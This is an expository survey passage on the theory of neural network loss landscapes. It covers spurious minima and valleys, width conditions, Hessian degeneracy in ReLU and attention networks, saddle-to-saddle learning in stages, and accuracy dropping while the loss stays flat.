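Wide nonlinear networks can have bad local minima, but under certain conditions a path leads from each of them to a lower loss without going uphill. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a single hidden unit and a single training example. The loss is

F(v, w) = (1 − vφ(w))², with φ(w) = −(w − 1)²/8.

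At (1, 1) the loss is 1. Nearby, v is positive and φ(w) is zero or negative, so the loss cannot fall below 1 and the point is a spurious local minimum. But F stays at 1 along the whole line w = 1, so one can move along it to negative v without raising the loss. From there, changing w can lower the loss, which is zero at (−8, 2), for example. Gradient descent would not move along the line by itself, because the gradient is zero everywhere on it. In Sun and colleagues' overview, the claim that training avoids such minima in practice is only a conjecture.

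A *spurious valley* is a connected component of the set where the loss is at most some level c, provided that component contains no global minimum. A *sub-optimal basin* is a closed, bounded set that contains no global minimum and where all points just outside the set have a higher loss. The example has a bad local minimum but neither a spurious valley nor a sub-optimal basin.

Sun and colleagues describe a theorem that rules out sub-optimal basins for any continuous activation and any convex loss, provided that the last hidden layer has at least n units, one for each training example, and the inputs all differ from one another in some coordinate. The main idea is simple when the activation is nonlinear enough. The outputs of the last hidden layer form a matrix with one column per example. If this matrix has rank n, some choice of W_L fits any targets exactly. The loss is convex in W_L, so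 it never rises on the straight line from the current W_L to that choice. If the rank is lower, a tiny change to the earlier layers raises it to n. This change can raise the loss by as little as we like, so no sub-optimal basin can block every path to an exact fit. The argument fails for a linear network when n exceeds d_0, because the rank of its hidden outputs is at most d_0 at any width.

Ruling out spurious valleys as well requires the activation to also be strictly monotonic, take every real value, and not be a combination of shifted copies of itself.

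The small initial change matters because a point can be a local minimum even when a descending path to a global minimum starts arbitrarily close to it. A theorem from the 1990s stated that sigmoid networks with one hidden layer of at least n units have no spurious local minima, but its proof showed only that such a path starts arbitrarily close to any point. Such paths also exist in the example above, where (1, 1) is a local minimum, but decreasing v alone from (1, 1.1) lowers the loss steadily until it reaches zero at v = −800. Sun and colleagues report a counterexample to the old theorem itself. For any three or more distinct one-dimensional inputs, some targets give a sigmoid network a spurious local minimum, however wide it is.

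The width condition is hard to relax in general. With n − 1 hidden units, some targets and activations create strict bad local minima, which are basins. The condition also demands far more width than practical networks have, since a network trained on a million images would need a million units in its last hidden layer. Experiments suggest that narrower networks can have benign landscapes too. In 2018, Timur Garipov and colleagues trained a 164-layer network three times on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. Regions of high loss separated the three solutions in the plane through them, but a simple curve of nearly constant loss connected two of them.

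Another result requires only as many weights as examples. For squared loss and one output, let G be the p × n matrix whose columns are the gradients of the network's output on each example, and let e be the vector of errors. The gradient of the loss is proportional to Ge. Where the columns of G are independent, this gradient is zero only if e = 0, so every stationary point in that region fits the data exactly. The remaining difficulty is to show that training stays in the region. Sun and colleagues note that researchers have proved this for extremely wide networks.

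### Sigmoid and convolutional networks

Zhou and Feng also proved versions of their theorems on risks, gradients and non-degenerate stationary points for networks that apply the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) in every layer, including the last. The sample's second moments no longer determine the empirical risk of these networks, so the short proof for linear networks does not work. The grid argument still works, and the sigmoid helps it.

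All outputs lie between 0 and 1. If the targets do too, the loss on an example is at most d_L/2. For fixed weights, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the two risks differ by more than t by

2 exp(−8nt²/d_L²).

A grid with spacing ε has at most (3RL/ε)^p points, so the gap at all of them is at most about

d_L √(p log(3RL/ε)/(8n)).

The bound for sigmoid networks does not contain the factor R^(2L) from the linear bound. Large weights can still make the loss steep, which requires a finer grid. But the sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, so when R is above 4 the steepness grows roughly like (R/4)^L, and its logarithm grows roughly like L log(R/4).

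The bound still contains the factor √p. With one output, 50,000 weights and a logarithmic term equal to 10, it falls below 0.1 only with more than about six million examples, although the loss never exceeds 0.5.

In 2018, Zhou and Feng studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at many positions in an image. Their bound on the gap between empirical and population risk also depends on the size of the weights only through a logarithm. It uses the number of free parameters, which counts each filter once however many positions it covers. They again matched the non-degenerate stationary points of the two risks.

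Many current networks do not meet these conditions. ReLU has a kink at zero, so the Hessian does not exist everywhere, and language models usually minimise cross-entropy rather than squared error. Training usually places no fixed limit on the norm of each layer, and many models have more weights than training examples.

### Are nonlinear networks less degenerate?

Smooth activations remove one major source of degeneracy. Compare the models vwx and v tanh(wx). In the first, doubling v and halving w changes nothing. In the second, it changes the function. If the model fits the data exactly, the Hessian of the squared loss is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. For the linear model, g = (wx, vx), and its two entries are always proportional, so the Hessian is singular. For tanh, they are

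tanh(wx) and vx(1 − tanh²(wx)),

which are not proportional if v and w are nonzero and the inputs have at least two different nonzero sizes. The Hessian is then invertible. Non-degeneracy is therefore plausible for small, smooth networks in which every unit is needed.

Large networks bring degeneracy back in other ways.

Any hidden unit can be replaced by two copies that split its outgoing weight in any proportion. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) prove that this turns a stationary point of a narrow network into a continuous family of stationary points of a wider one. Their theorem also covers convolutional filters and attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a sequence.

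Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, as in a linear network.

The output of a basic attention head depends on its query matrix Q and key matrix K only through the product QKᵀ. Replacing Q by QP and Kᵀ by P^(-1)Kᵀ therefore leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix P. If the head has dimension 64, P has 4,096 free entries. Each such head contains a small two-layer linear network, with all of its degeneracy.

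If a network fits all n examples exactly under squared loss, the Hessian of the empirical risk has rank at most n d_L. If the network has more than n d_L weights, the Hessian is therefore singular.

The condition that lets Zhou and Feng match stationary points is therefore no more realistic for most large nonlinear networks than for linear ones.

### Learning in stages

Much of the theory of stagewise learning in linear networks depends on the conserved differences between layers. Rawal and DeWeese calculated what happens to this law for a general activation σ. The difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers changes at a rate that depends on

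zσ′(z) − σ(z),

where z is the input to a hidden unit. For linear units and ReLU this is zero, so the difference is conserved exactly. For tanh it is about −⅔z³ near zero, which is tiny when the weights are small. This is why the linear escape times also hold for smooth nonlinear networks.

The function a network learns as it escapes the first saddle can also be simpler than the target. Rawal and DeWeese study targets that combine several nonlinear features. At the first saddle, a network with one output learns a single linear function in the direction of the average of yx, rather than one feature after another. All the features contribute to this average in fixed proportions. The theory requires this average to be nonzero, so it does not cover a target such as the product of two independent ±1 inputs.

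For deep ReLU networks, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study the directions in which gradient descent leaves the origin. In the best such direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. This guarantees a factor of only 2 at layer 16, a much weaker preference for low rank than the rank-one escape of linear networks. They conjecture that training then moves from saddle to saddle. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved such a sequence for some linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data. Whether deeper networks follow such a sequence throughout training remains open.

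Zhang and colleagues offer the broadest account so far. They call a function simple if the network could compute it with few units. For linear networks this means low rank, for ReLU networks few kinks, for convolutional networks few filters, and for attention models few heads. Each stationary point of a narrow network reappears in a wider one, usually as a saddle. Paths connect these saddles, and along them the wide network behaves like a narrow one, for example because two of its units have identical weights and so receive identical gradients. In small experiments with six architectures, training paused at a function that needed one unit and then moved on to one that needed two.

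They find two different reasons why networks first learn a function that a single unit could represent. In two-layer linear networks, components with larger singular values of Σ_yx grow faster. If the two largest singular values are 2 and 1 and the weights start at a scale of 0.0001, the second component has reached only about 0.01 when the first reaches order one. Components with equal singular values grow together.

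In attention without the usual softmax normalisation, the starting weights can determine which head learns first. Each head's output is a product of three weights, so a small weight u grows roughly like du/dt = u². Suppose one head starts at 0.01 and another at 0.009. When the first reaches 1, the second is only at 0.08, even though the heads differ only in their starting weights. Under du/dt = u, the second would be at 0.9. Such a model can therefore learn in stages even when all parts of the task are equally strong. Zhang and colleagues prove their results on stationary points and on the connecting paths, but they describe their arguments about the path of training as heuristic.

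*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) notes that full transformers also often plateau and then improve suddenly when they learn regression tasks or formal languages. The paper analyses multi-head softmax attention on a task where some past positions matter more than others, and again finds saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The evidence for transformers comes mainly from controlled tasks. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the same architectures can learn smoothly, without these stages, from a different initialization.

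### Accuracy can fall while the loss stays flat

A classifier's predictions can change greatly while its loss stays nearly flat. *The Accuracy Well* (Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky, October 2026) reports that networks with very small starting weights often become accurate early, then get much worse, and recover only much later. This pattern occurred in ReLU networks on handwritten digits, in convolutional networks on small photographs, and in deep linear networks. On the photographs, training and test accuracy rose and fell together.

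Accuracy depends only on which output is largest, so a network can classify well while its outputs are still tiny. For example, a two-layer linear network might have 100 hidden units and a separate input for each of five symbols, with output A correct for four symbols and output B for the fifth. The singular values of the target map are then √4 = 2 and 1. If time is scaled so that each component grows at the rate of its singular value, the fifth symbol's score for B grows like exp(2t) while the weights are tiny. Its score for A starts as a random error about a tenth as large but grows like exp(3t). If the error is positive, it overtakes the correct score at about t = 2.3, and the network misclassifies the fifth symbol. If the starting weights are small enough, the loss has barely changed by then. The network corrects the mistake later, when it learns the weaker component.

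Gusev and colleagues prove an extreme version for two-layer linear networks that learn a random rule assigning one of many outputs to each input. In the limit of small starting weights, followed by the limit of large networks, accuracy rises to 100%, falls to 0, then returns to 100% and stays there if the hidden layer is wide enough. If the rule instead gives every input a different output, all the singular values are equal and accuracy never falls. For deeper networks with ordinary random weights, they prove the rise and the move to a rank-one classifier. The recovery is unproved because existing convergence theorems do not rule out training ending at a map whose rank is too low.

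The theorems cover only linear networks, but a ReLU network trained on the digits went through similar stages. Near its lowest accuracy, fewer hidden units contributed to its predictions, and it predicted fewer of the ten classes. Both numbers rose again as accuracy recovered. The drop in accuracy appeared with several optimizers, though it was smaller with Adam. With larger starting weights, accuracy usually rose more steadily.
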